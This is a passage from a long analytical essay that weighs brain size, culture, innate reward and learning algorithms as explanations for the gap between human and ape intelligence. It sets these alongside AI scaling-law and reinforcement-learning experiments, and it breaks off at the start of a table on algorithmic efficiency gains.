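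Tatu thus gained about 27 signs a year at first and only about two a year afterwards. The slowdown doesn't prove she had reached a limit, because she left the original project at around age five. But even her early progress was slow by human standards, since most five-year-olds know several thousand words.

Human upbringing changes what apes can do. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) reports that nearly every ape raised in a home or taught a language points to answer questions. A chimpanzee called Gua, for example, pointed to her nose when asked where it was. The paper presents this as evidence against the claim by Michael Tomasello and his colleagues that apes point only to ask for things, never to inform. Smaller differences in care matter too. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* describes two groups of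 nursery-raised chimpanzees who were cared for differently and differed in how well they cooperated and shared attention with people.

Upbringing may also have made the difference in experiments with stone tools. Some human-raised apes learned to make and use sharp flakes after watching people do it. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* reports that none of eleven chimpanzees did so without a demonstration. The follow-up, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, reports that chimpanzees didn't learn by watching either. But the successful apes were bonobos and orangutans, so the difference could also be due to species.

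The limits are clearest in imitation. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reviews experiments on apes that people had raised or trained. In one, these apes and 30-month-old children both copied simple, familiar actions with objects, but the children were almost twice as accurate. Other apes mostly failed. After several months of two or three imitation lessons a day, five days a week, two chimpanzees copied nearly half of the actions people showed them. Across the studies, apes remained poor at copying new actions and gestures that involve no object, such as a wave.

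Subiaul concludes that experience can't explain the remaining difference, and that people evolved specialized mechanisms for copying gestures and tool use. The first conclusion is stronger than the second, because these apes had far more human experience than others, and some had direct training, so more of the same would probably not have closed the gap. But specialized mechanisms are only one possible explanation. The apes also had much smaller brains than children, and may have had less desire to copy an action that achieved nothing.

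### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans are more intelligent in general or especially good at learning from others. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward, comparing amounts and choosing a tool. The social tasks included copying a solution and following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

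On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both chose correctly about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes 33 to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that a talent for social learning appears early in children and lets them acquire most other human skills later. On this account, extra brain tissue at first helps children learn from the people around them rather than improving every ability.

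The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence against general intelligence than they look. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about three times as much as a baboon's. If the tests can hardly detect the effect of that difference, they can't show that another threefold increase brought humans no general advantage. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the toddlers had reached the same level in a quarter of the time.

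One objection is that the children did better on social tasks because they had more relevant experience. Leavens and colleagues point out that children in such studies have grown up with people pointing things out to them every day, while most of the apes have not, and that the apes are tested in cages and the children are not. In an earlier study of pointing, apes scored lower than children on average, but the two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children. However, two animals is a very small sample, and Herrmann's apes had also grown up in close contact with people. Differences in experience probably explain part of the gap in understanding gestures. They are a less convincing explanation for the gap in copying new actions, which apes find difficult even when raised by humans.

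### A store of knowledge built by other people

A child learns from teachers who themselves learned from others, so even a short lesson can contain discoveries that took many lifetimes. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes teach deliberately. Adults mostly tolerate a young ape that watches them. In his interview with Patel, Shulman said other primates invent techniques but forget them too easily to build on them. He compared this with Tasmania, whose small, isolated population lost some of its fishing methods. Archaeologists still argue about that example.

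Simple arithmetic shows why forgetting matters so much. A group's store of skills stops growing when it loses skills as fast as it invents them, at

number of skills = people × inventions per person ÷ share of skills lost per generation

Suppose that 1,000 people together invent one new skill per generation. If the group loses half its skills each generation, it eventually levels off at two skills. If it loses only 2%, it levels off at 50, although nobody has become more inventive. A group with more skills can then feed more people, who invent more. With the same invention rate per person and the same 2% loss, a group of 10,000 levels off at 500 skills.

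History supports the idea that experience can grow without a matching change in the brain. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. Brains haven't grown noticeably since farming began, so culture must explain most of the difference between what foragers and engineers can do.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, extends this explanation to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much effective training computation as a chimpanzee's. A factor of three comes from size, a factor of two from slower development, and the remaining factor of about 1.7 from small changes in architecture. He thinks language mattered far more than this tenfold increase, because it gave each person a compressed version of what everyone before them had learned.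 The data available to each person therefore grows with the population, which isn't true for chimpanzees. Even if it grew only as the square root of the population, a million people would provide 1,000 times as much data as one.

Cannell's figures for raw experience are less convincing. He gives chimpanzees about 10^8 seconds of learning (about three years) and humans 10^9 (about 32 years). But chimpanzees live for decades, so the real difference in learning time is much smaller, and his explanation depends almost entirely on the quality of what people learn.

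Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, uses a similar account to argue against the prediction that an AI system will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did compared with other animals. He says the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information to the next generation. A brain that makes two adjustments per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion per generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

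That figure equates one adjustment in a brain with one generation of natural selection, and nobody has a common unit for the two. Pope's main argument holds as long as the difference is very large. AI developers already use most of their computation to train large models rather than to run an evolution-like search for better designs, so he sees no comparable amount of wasted learning that they could start using. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data.

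### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks that Pope misunderstands the biology. Besides genes, animals have many ways to pass on what they have gained. Their young imitate them and inherit altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, which he takes as a sign that evolution had already given animals a way to learn a great deal by imitation. If this ability was so easy to evolve and so valuable, lacking it can't be what held other animals back. However, even apes copy new gestures poorly, so mirror neurons evidently aren't enough to make an animal a good imitator.

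Kulveit's objection about timing is harder to answer. Once culture became important, perhaps ten thousand generations of natural selection adapted people to it. Our exceptional ability to learn from others may therefore be a result of culture rather than what started it. Kulveit compares assuming that this ability came first to inferring from the friendliness of chihuahuas that their wolf ancestors must have been unusually friendly. Fire, cooperation or symbolic language could have come first and made better social learning worthwhile.

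He also imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits gains a magical advantage. Animals there might have been able to pass on plenty of information for millions of years without finding the string, and whoever found it would suddenly pull ahead. If language was like that, the human transition looks more like Yudkowsky's rare discovery than like a steady increase in data. One reader replied that without symbolic language, the other channels carry hardly any general knowledge. Kulveit answered that this supports his point, because language is the kind of invention that can appear suddenly.

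He concludes that nobody understands the transition well enough to draw firm lessons from it about AI. His criticism weakens Pope's claim to know why humans pulled ahead, and it applies equally to anyone who cites human evolution as evidence that AI will improve suddenly. It doesn't affect the narrower conclusion about the last 12,000 years, when people's abilities grew enormously but their brains hardly changed.

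### Experience needs a brain that can use it

A human upbringing gives an ape a few hundred signs and some skill at pointing and copying, while it gives a child language and everything that people can learn through language. If brains and experience contributed separately to ability, the same upbringing would add about as much to both. The effect of experience must therefore depend on the brain, and it makes little sense to ask how much of an ability is due to each. What a child's brain can do may depend just as heavily on experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, though nobody could ethically test this.

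Culture can therefore explain why engineers know more than foragers with similar brains, but not by itself why children learn so much more than chimpanzees raised in the same home. Shulman's side can attribute that gap to brain size, since AI scaling laws also imply that more data won't reduce a small model's error below a certain level. Yudkowsky's side can answer that apes lack an algorithm for learning from others. Rearing studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because the apes differ from children in brain size, wiring and motivation together. A lack of incentive is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the two chimpanzees given months of imitation lessons had presumably earned rewards for copying and still failed about half the time.

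## Motivation and the brain's reward signals

A trainer can give a chimpanzee food for copying a gesture, but most children copy people because they enjoy it. In Shulman's mapping, that enjoyment comes from the reward function, the innate signals that make some outcomes pleasant, painful or interesting. If humans are born with rewards that make them better pupils, they could become far more capable than apes without having a better learning algorithm. Reward is also the hardest of the three inputs to measure, because nobody can directly measure what a brain treats as good.

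### Learning from surprise

Most of what neuroscientists know about reward comes from studying dopamine, a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain send to many other regions. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, these cells become more active when a reward is better than predicted, become less active when it is worse, and don't respond to a fully predicted reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea of prediction errors to psychologists' experiments on animal learning. Those experiments inspired AI algorithms, and researchers later found that the activity of dopamine cells closely matched the algorithms.

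In the simplest version, an animal has an estimate V of how much reward to expect. After receiving a reward R, it updates the estimate:

new V = old V + α × (R − old V)

The difference R − V is the prediction error, which dopamine seems to carry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies this rule to monkeys that earn large and small rewards. It counts a large reward as 1 and, for one of the monkeys, a small reward as 0.2. Suppose this monkey expects nothing at first and α is 0.5. The first large reward gives an error of 1 and raises V to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75. If a small reward comes next, the error is 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.55, and V falls to 0.475 even though the monkey received a reward.

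A fuller version, temporal difference learning, also uses changes in expectation before any reward arrives. If an animal's prospects suddenly improve and the change was predictable, the moments leading up to it must have been worth more than the animal thought. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that this lets an animal connect events that are far apart in time. The activity of dopamine cells fits the theory. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that they respond to signals that predict a reward as well as to the reward itself. When a reward is late, their activity dips at the expected time and rises when the reward comes.

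Recent experiments complicate this account. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning which neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine tracked the errors in those predictions too, so it signals more than reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn at a rate proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, a mouse learns about ten times as much from each, so it learns the same amount in an hour. The simple rule above doesn't predict this. The result also suggests that measuring an animal's experience by counting examples, as AI developers count training data, can be misleading.

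None of these models explains where R comes from. A programmer writes the rule that sets it in an AI system, and evolution must have supplied something that does the same job in animals.

### Innate rewards and learned ideas

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that mostly doesn't. The learning part consists mainly of the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep region that receives a large supply of dopamine. The other part, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs inborn reflexes and supplies the rewards. He argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem.

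Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, allow a fixed set of reflexes to reward or punish things as abstract as losing a colleague's respect. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, illustrates them with spiders. A small visual center in the midbrain detects a dark shape scuttling towards the body, and the person flinches. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at the time, including the idea of a spider. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to cause alarm, even though genes contain no information about English.

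Some evidence supports the parts of this theory. In the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone describes young songbirds that memorize an adult's song and then practice it thousands of times. Their dopamine cells respond to whether each note comes out closer to the memorized song or further from it, so the bird generates its own reward by comparing a sound with a memory. This error signal goes quiet when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center, so even a tiny brain seems to use many training signals. In mice, researchers have found hypothalamus circuits that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

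These findings don't establish that the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think the cortex has specialized abilities from birth. If they are right, people may copy gestures better than apes because they are born with circuits for copying, which would count as architecture rather than reward.

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, it doesn't follow that reward makes an animal intelligent. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he considers AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. It becomes superhuman at winning when it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and would become superhuman at losing if a programmer swapped the two numbers. The reward changes what the program is good at but hardly affects how good it gets. Byrnes is mostly interested in how reward changes what a program is good at,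 because he wants to know which rewards would make a powerful AI care about people. Reward can explain differences in intelligence only if some rewards lead a learner to more widely useful skills than others do, or help it learn them faster.

### Marblestone's argument

In 2025, Marblestone argued that AI depends on architectures, learning rules and training signals, and that researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. Language models learn mainly from one simple target, predicting the next piece of text. He suspects that evolution gave the brain many targets, for different regions and stages of development, which together work like a curriculum.

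He cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how a curriculum could grow from a crude detector for events in which one thing makes another move. Hands often cause the movement, so the system can learn what a hand looks like from the detector's examples. People tend to look towards hands, so the system can then learn to tell where a person is looking. An infant who can do that can attend to whatever its mother is attending to, which helps it learn by imitation.

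Marblestone's three ingredients include architecture and learning rules, which Shulman's list leaves out, but not model size or experience. Shulman gives size and the length of childhood at least as much weight as motivation. They agree that reward matters, but Marblestone's argument doesn't support the rest of the mapping between biology and AI.

Marblestone's view of human evolution also competes with Yudkowsky's. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that a mouse's cortex is much like a human's, and that he leans towards thinking there was already potential to expand it but no incentive to do so. Patel suggested that a larger cortex became more useful once our ancestors could learn from an elder how to make a spear. On this account, a change in social rewards made each added gram of brain more valuable, whereas Yudkowsky attributes this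 to better algorithms. The two accounts fit the growth of hominin brains about equally well. Marblestone cautions that the human cortex may have changed too, and that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details".

### What fits in a genome

Marblestone and Patel also appeal to the small size of the genome. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, worked out the numbers in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Picking one target out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits of information, so a full list of connections would need

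10^14 connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits in total. A list of the brain's individual connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome contained nothing else. Genes must therefore specify rules for building a brain and leave most connections to growth and learning. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be as short as a line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up very little room.

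But a learning algorithm is also short, and so is an instruction to enlarge the cortex. Marblestone himself says that the code for an eight-layer Transformer is hardly longer than for a three-layer one. The calculation shows that the genome can't store a finished adult brain connection by connection. It gives no reason to prefer reward to size or better algorithms, since a few genes could change any of them.

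Zador drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He argued that most animal behavior is innate rather than learned, that the genome stores it as compact wiring rules, and that AI researchers should copy this. In 2024 Alexei Koulakov, Zador and colleagues tested how much compression is possible by having a small artificial network generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. They could shrink the description of the large network by several orders of magnitude, and it sometimes performed nearly as well before any training as a fully trained network. A small genome could therefore encode considerable innate skill.

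Marblestone has better evidence from the variety of brain cells. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a learning network can repeat a few cell types many times, while hard-wired circuits need many types because molecules on the cells' surfaces determine which neurons connect. This fits Byrnes's division well. However, the same regions control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which also require specialized circuits. The study was also done in mice, so it can't show that a change in these regions made humans cleverer than chimpanzees.

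### Evolving rewards in a simulation

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested whether reward alone can make a learner more successful. They simulated an agent in a small grid with two boxes that could contain food. The agent's fitness depended only on how much it ate. They tried many reward functions, let an agent learn under each one for a lifetime, and kept those that led to the highest fitness.

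The best reward functions also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, even when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. An agent rewarded for opening them had learned how by the time food appeared, much as young animals learn useful skills by playing. The experiment isolated the effect of reward more cleanly than any study of living animals has, because the learning algorithm and the world were the same throughout, so the reward function must have caused the difference.

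In later work with Jonathan Sorg, they explained why such rewards help. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would do best with fitness as its reward. Extra rewards are useful because real learners have short lives and limited brains. Good rewards can therefore partly replace size, experience or a better algorithm, and a learner that has plenty of these should gain less from them. This argument soundly supports Marblestone's claim for animals, but it supports the claim less well for AI because developers can buy more computation. No one can infer from a small grid how much a large model would gain.

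### Copying, play and curiosity

The best-known behavioral evidence for human rewards comes from copying. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, and included steps that did nothing. The chimpanzees copied the useless steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped them when it was transparent and they could see that the steps had no effect. The children copied everything in both cases.

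Copying steps that seem pointless looks foolish in a laboratory, but it is valuable in a culture whose methods nobody fully understands. Patel mentions a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows a long procedure exactly, so anyone who skips a step that seems pointless may die. An inborn pleasure in copying would protect a child from this mistake and help skills build up over generations.

Children may not copy for pleasure, though. Derek Lyons and his colleagues found in 2007 that children kept performing useless steps even after an adult told them to leave out anything silly. They concluded that children assume an adult's deliberate actions are necessary for the result. If so, children differ from chimpanzees in what they infer, which has more to do with the learning algorithm than with reward. Children also spend years with adults who praise them for doing things properly, so experience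 could explain part of the difference.

Play and curiosity raise similar problems. People continue to play and explore as adults, which would give them more to learn from, but adult bonobos play too. Upbringing also strongly affects curiosity. Sofia Forss and colleagues (2015) put unfamiliar objects near orangutans and found that those in zoos approached quickly while wild ones kept away. Zoo and wild orangutans presumably have much the same innate rewards, but a wild animal has reason to fear strange things and less time to spare. Comparing well-fed people with wild apes will therefore exaggerate any inborn difference in curiosity.

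### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeding can change an animal's emotions directly. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia in which he and his successors bred only the foxes that were least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them. They never selected for intelligence. In 2005, Brian Hare and his colleagues hid food and pointed to the hiding place. Young foxes from the tame line followed the gesture as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from an ordinary line.

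The fox experiment is better evidence than a comparison of species, because the two lines had a recent common origin and the breeders chose which trait to change. Changing the foxes' fear and friendliness evidently also gave them a social skill, which supports Shulman's suggestion that motivation affects what an animal can learn from others. But the foxes may already have had this skill and been too afraid to show it, since a frightened fox watches the stranger rather than the finger. Following a gesture is also a small part of intelligence. And breeding may have changed more than emotion, since Erin Hecht and colleagues (2021) found differences in several brain regions, both in the tame foxes and in a line bred for aggression.

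### Dopamine in apes and humans

Human and ape brains also differ in their dopamine systems. *Molecular and Cellular Reorganization of Neural Circuits in the Human Lineage* (Sousa, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) compared gene activity in 16 brain regions of six humans, five chimpanzees and five macaques. The striatum had the most genes whose activity differed between species. Two genes for making dopamine were more active there in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. The team then examined 45 more brains from nine primate species and found that the human striatum had the most neurons with one of the enzymes needed to make dopamine.

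In the cortex, humans, monkeys and orangutans have such neurons, but chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas don't. Macaques have them but aren't cleverer than chimpanzees, so the cells can't explain much by themselves. Genes for three dopamine receptors were also less active in the human striatum, which may partly cancel the effect of extra dopamine. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* reports that cells with this enzyme make up 16% of the mouse striatum's interneurons (neurons with local connections), while primates mostly have a closely related type. Having many of these cells is clearly not a sign of high intelligence.

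*The nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum exhibit greater dopaminergic innervation in humans* (Hirter, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports that humans have more dopamine fibers than other primates in two brain regions involved in reward. It also reports that humans have more in the nucleus accumbens than expected even for such a large brain. The result depends on dividing fiber length by the number of neurons.

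| Nucleus accumbens (chimpanzee = 1) | Chimpanzee | Bonobo | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber length in a given volume | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Neurons in a given volume | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Fiber length per neuron | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Bonobos have more dopamine fiber than humans in the same volume of tissue. Humans have far more per neuron, largely because their neurons are so widely spaced. Dividing by neurons is reasonable, since the fibers deliver dopamine to neurons, but the study included only six humans, and they varied a great deal. Hirter and colleagues also expected monkeys that form lasting pairs to have more dopamine than other monkeys, but found that they did not.

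*A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids* (Raghanti, Edler and colleagues, 2018) reports that the striatum has more dopamine and serotonin, and less acetylcholine, in humans than in other primates. It proposes that an early form of this chemistry made our ancestors more sensitive to one another, which led to cooperation, reliance on tradition and eventually language. The anthropologist Clifford Jolly, who was not on the team, told Scientific American that the link between brain chemistry and temperament "remains a hypothesis, although a strongly-founded one". The measurements come from living species, so they can't show whether the chemistry changed before or after brains grew larger.

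These results are also hard to use in support of Shulman or Marblestone because, in Byrnes's scheme, the striatum belongs to the part of the brain that learns. More dopamine there might strengthen the teaching signal, much like a higher learning rate, without changing what the brain finds rewarding. To compare reward functions, researchers would have to look at the hypothalamus and brainstem. The size of the striatum does not help their case either. Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, found that the striatum is about twice as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the whole brain is 3.7 times as large.

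### Genes for staying in school

Perseverance and interest help people stay in education, so geneticists have looked for variants that affect schooling without affecting cognitive test scores. Perline Demange and colleagues (2021) used genome-wide association studies of schooling in 1.1 million people and of cognitive test scores in about 258,000. They subtracted the genetic influences on test scores from those on schooling. The remaining influences involved 157 places in the genome and accounted for 57% of the genetic variation in schooling. They were associated with personality traits such as openness to experience, but also with a higher risk of some psychiatric disorders.

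Margherita Malanchini and colleagues (2024) followed more than 10,000 children in England and Wales from age 7 to 16 and found that the link between these variants and school achievement grew stronger with age. The link also appeared in comparisons of siblings, so differences between families can't fully explain it. Curiosity could explain why the link grew stronger, as it could for the common variants linked to IQ. But the variants could also work in other ways, for example by making a child easier to teach or better at sitting still.

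There is good evidence that inherited differences in something like motivation affect what people achieve. But it does little to support or refute Shulman's suggestion that motivation explains part of the genetic variation in cognitive ability, because Demange and colleagues removed everything that schooling and test scores have in common. If a genetic variant makes children curious and their curiosity raises their scores, the subtraction removes that effect too. A fairer test would find variants linked to curiosity in early childhood and check whether, among siblings, they predict later gains in ability.

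### Explaining too much with reward

A defender of the reward account can attribute almost any difference to reward. If chimpanzees don't copy gestures, perhaps they don't care to. If one person is better at mathematics than another, perhaps she has always enjoyed it more. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that many combinations of an agent's goals and its skill at pursuing them produce exactly the same behavior. An animal that never copies, for example, may lack the ability or the desire. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

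Byrnes argues that AI will eventually need brain-like learning with a reward function. He points out that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and billions of dollars. One reader replied that new drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. The reader thought that reward mattered but was not the main reason for the gap. Both explanations fit the facts, and nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to reward.

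Researchers can separate motivation from learning by measuring each on its own. Tommy Blanchard and colleagues (2015) found that monkeys would give up part of a drink to find out early whether they had won a gamble, although knowing couldn't change the result. The amount they gave up is a measure of their curiosity. Researchers could use similar methods to find out how much effort apes and children will put into exploring a new object or copying a stranger, and only then test how much they learn.

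If apes and children who were equally eager still learned at very different rates, reward would not be the main reason for the difference. Chimpanzees' poor results in imitation lessons suggest that this is the case, though a food reward may not hold an animal's attention as well as real interest does. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported in 2022 that people's effort during an IQ test has only a minor effect on their scores. This is evidence against the idea that low scorers simply aren't trying, but years of curiosity may still build ability.

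Comparing the anatomy of humans and other apes could provide another test. If their hypothalamus and brainstem turned out to be as similar as the cortical cell types that Jorstad and colleagues compared, and wired in the same way, humans would be unlikely to have the new social rewards that Marblestone's account depends on. This would weaken Shulman's argument less, because he could still attribute the difference between humans and chimpanzees to brain size and a longer childhood.

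## Experiments on size, data, reward and algorithms in AI

AI developers can retrain a network with more parameters, more data, a different reward or a different algorithm while keeping everything else the same, whereas nobody can raise the same chimpanzee twice and change only its rewards. Their experiments therefore test the AI part of Shulman's argument far more directly than biology tests the rest. They have also produced a formula that can be applied to the brain, and the result fits poorly with a simple version of the mapping between AI and biology.

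### Size and data

The Chinchilla scaling laws come from an experiment by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. One formula described the results well:

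L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little data.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and refitted the formula. One of the original study's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

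| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | About 70 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | About 20 |

The last column gives the number of tokens per parameter that reaches the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for their model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives the following losses for Chinchilla and larger versions of it.

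| Change from Chinchilla | Computation | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10× the parameters | 10× | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 10× the data | 10× | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 3.2× of each | 10× | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 10× of each | 100× | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Ten times the computation removes 29% of the avoidable loss if it all goes into model size, 27% if it all goes into data, and 34% if it is split between them. Growing one input alone soon stops helping. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text as Chinchilla would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and data. These differences look small because most of the loss is unavoidable. A model with a loss of 1.974 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and a perfect predictor would give it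 only about 16%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that used the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, including a broad test of academic knowledge, on which it scored more than seven percentage points higher.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the training budget because the exponents a and b are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, a million times more computation lowers the ratio by only about 30%. But this ratio is best only for developers who want the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers train small models on far more data than the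 rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

The formula is also less reliable far from the data behind it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions for large models get worse as the gap in computation between them and the fitted models grows. Shulman said in 2021 that because scaling laws had held over eight or nine factors of ten, he was confident about the next couple, but not about ten more. The models used to fit the formula were also all Transformers. Their design was fixed, as Shulman noted of an earlier set of scaling experiments, so the formula shows what size and data contribute once somebody has found a good architecture.

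### Training by reward

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it further by reinforcement learning. It attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out how the results improve with computation. For a fixed model and set of problems, the share of new problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

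gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

C is the computation used for reward training, M is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, ten times M gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times M gives 99%. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

Several changes that engineers had thought important, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, however, raised the ceiling itself from 52% to 61%, and the choice of loss function also made a large difference to it. The reward was the same throughout these comparisons, so the learning algorithm affects how much a model can gain from a given reward.

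*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also reports that, in the same experiments, a much larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters after a sixth of the reward training. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which larger models learned more from each example. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size rises predictably with computation in reinforcement learning too. Model size, experience and reward therefore strengthen one another, so the measured effect of changing one depends on the levels of the others.

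The amount of reward training is easier to vary than the quality of the reward. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats quality as a separate input. Checking only the final answer takes little computation but gives the model little information, while scoring each step gives it more information but takes more computation. Nobody has yet found a formula for reward quality as simple as the one for size and data.

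Researchers also disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original models often solved more. On a planning task that one of the original models almost never solved on the first attempt, training raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

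Cheng and colleagues sorted one model's solutions by strategy. After reward training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 answers from the original model, although a larger sample might have included it. Reward training seems mainly to change which strategies a model tends to use, which is close to what motivation does in Shulman's account of animals.

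### Algorithms as the fourth input

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), efficiency has improved about two- to sixfold a year, while the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. On those figures, better algorithms have contributed about as much to AI progress as added computation.

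An earlier analysis estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period to find out which ones produced the gain. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding estimates for untested ones still gave less than a hundredfold.

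In experiments that varied model size, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the largest computing budgets of 2023 gave a total improvement in efficiency of 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
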